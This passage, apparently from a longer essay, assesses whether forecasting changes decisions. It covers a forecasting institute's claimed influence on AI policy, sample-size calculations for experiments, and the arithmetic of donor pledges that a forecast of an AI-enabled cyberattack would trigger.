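| The size of social science experiments | A working paper | Yes, if researchers put the forecast into the calculation |
| Official reports on AI | Citations that anyone can check | A citation doesn't show that anybody decided anything |

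The institute's most important claims are the hardest to check. Its chief executive says that it informed AI companies' policies on scaling up their models and advised senior US national security officials, but that he can't publish the details. There is good reason for secrecy, since a company won't ask how its model could help somebody make a pathogen if it expects the answer to be published. The institute has shown details to its funders, who can judge better than outsiders. Coefficient Giving closed its forecasting fund but kept making grants it considers important, which is consistent with either a good record or a mixed one.

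The best-documented case of forecasts influencing a decision is Open Philanthropy's call for better AI benchmarks. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, forecasters expected AI to reach the top of most existing benchmarks within a few years, and progress on those benchmarks did not explain why people disagreed about the danger. The chief executive says Open Philanthropy told him that these findings partly inspired its call. The forecasts underestimated the pace of progress, but faster progress made new benchmarks even more necessary.

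Open Philanthropy might well have issued the call anyway, because Steinhardt's results, published in 2022, had already shown scores rising years earlier than forecast. It also funded Metaculus's forecasting contests between people and language models through a call for projects that test AI on realistic tasks, apparently the same call.

A less dramatic example from social science shows how a forecast can change a decision. The Social Science Prediction Platform collects researchers' forecasts of what studies will find. An economist who works on it said she would no longer run an experiment without using forecasts to decide how many people to recruit. The number needed is inversely proportional to the square of the expected effect, so halving the forecast effect quadruples the cost of recruitment. By the usual standards, an experimenter who expects an effect of 0.2 standard deviations needs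 about 390 people in each group, and one who expects 0.1 needs about 1,570.

The same calculation would apply to another trial of whether AI helps people do laboratory work. The economist adds that a small panel would be enough, because five forecasts capture much of the benefit of averaging.

Citations are more ambiguous. The chief executive lists the International AI Safety Report, RAND reports, *The New York Times* and *The Economist* among those that cite the institute. He says it should be compared with public research groups such as Our World in Data, whose benefits are also spread among many readers. The comparison is fair but sets a high standard, because millions of people look up facts on Our World in Data. He concedes that forecasting's impact has been "far from the dream I've long had for it". He was also disappointed by how well experts and superforecasters predicted AI progress,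 and says the institute is now trying to identify which forecasters deserve trust.

A good way to settle whether forecasts change decisions would be to give them to a random half of a group of officials and compare what the two halves decide. An economist is planning a randomised trial of how forecasts affect decisions in her field. A single ministry could run a simpler test by writing down its plan before and after seeing the forecast. If the plan almost never changes, the ministry can cancel the forecasting contract.

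### Money that a forecast releases

A donor can also make sure a forecast has consequences by deciding in advance what to do when it reaches a certain level. The essay by Sentinel's head compares this with disaster relief, where a flood forecast lets aid workers start before the water arrives. In its example, a donor pledges $100 million in case an AI-enabled cyberattack does more than $1 billion of damage, and releases the money early if a trusted forecast reaches 5%, 50% or 75%.

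How often would such a pledge pay out? Suppose forecasters put the chance of the attack at 1% today. If they are well calibrated, an attack follows 5% of the times their forecast climbs to 5%. The chance of reaching 5%, multiplied by 5%, can't then exceed the 1% chance of an attack, so the forecast will get there at most one time in five. The same reasoning gives the other rows:

| Forecast reaches | Highest chance of this, starting from 1% | Chance that no attack follows |
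|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20% | 95% |
| 50% | 2% | 50% |
| 75% | 1.3% | 25% |

A donor who releases the whole $100 million when the forecast reaches 5% should expect to spend up to $20 million on average. If she releases $10 million at 5%, $40 million at 50% and $50 million at 75%, the average falls to at most $3.5 million. The early money will nearly always prove unnecessary, so it should go to preparations that are cheap compared with the damage they would prevent. At a 5% chance of an attack, spending $10 million makes sense if it would prevent more than $200 million in damage.

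Some attacks will come without warning, and the forecast will jump from 1% to 100% after the damage is done. Early spending on slow work, such as training staff and building backup systems, helps in these cases too.

The essay suggests that pledges let donors cover dangers they don't believe in. This is true if the money is released only after an attack. A donor who puts the chance of an attack at 0.1% would then expect a $100 million pledge to cost her $100,000. The claim is less true if a forecast can also release the money, because other people's forecasts could then cost her $100 million even if no attack happens.

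The wording of the question matters as much as the probability that releases the money. Suppose that probability is 5% and the true chance of an attack is a steady 2% a year. An accurate forecast for the next five years would start at 9.6% and release the money immediately, while one for the next 12 months would stay at 2% and never release it. The donor should ask every month about the same length of time ahead, because the forecast for a fixed deadline falls as the deadline approaches, even if the danger hasn't changed.

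She also has to choose whose forecast to trust. Someone could push up a market price cheaply, as the arithmetic on sponsored markets showed. A panel is harder to manipulate but slow. An AI forecaster at $8 an answer could run every day for about $2,900 a year, but its answers vary from run to run, so one odd result could trigger the payment. The donor could take the median of several systems and require it to stay above 5% for two weeks. She should avoid a system that never gives a probability below 3%, since its forecasts would always be close to the 5% threshold.

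Such a pledge covers only the dangers somebody thought to list. The essayist says he did not foresee the Wagner group's march on Moscow in 2023, or that its leader would suddenly give up. He therefore recommends also paying for teams that can respond to any kind of emergency.

Institutions can commit to acting on a forecast without setting aside $100 million. The Federation of American Scientists' *Collaborative Intelligence* proposes that a government-funded research centre work with bodies such as the National Security Council and the Department of Homeland Security, so that the people who will use the forecasts help write the questions. It also recommends reviewing whether each question matters to policy and having a way to write new questions quickly in a crisis. A ministry considering a $20 million backup system to guard against a $100 million loss could announce that it will build the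 system if the forecast probability of the loss stays above 20%. Sentinel's head says forecasters are especially keen to work on questions they know will affect an important decision, so the announcement might also improve the forecast.
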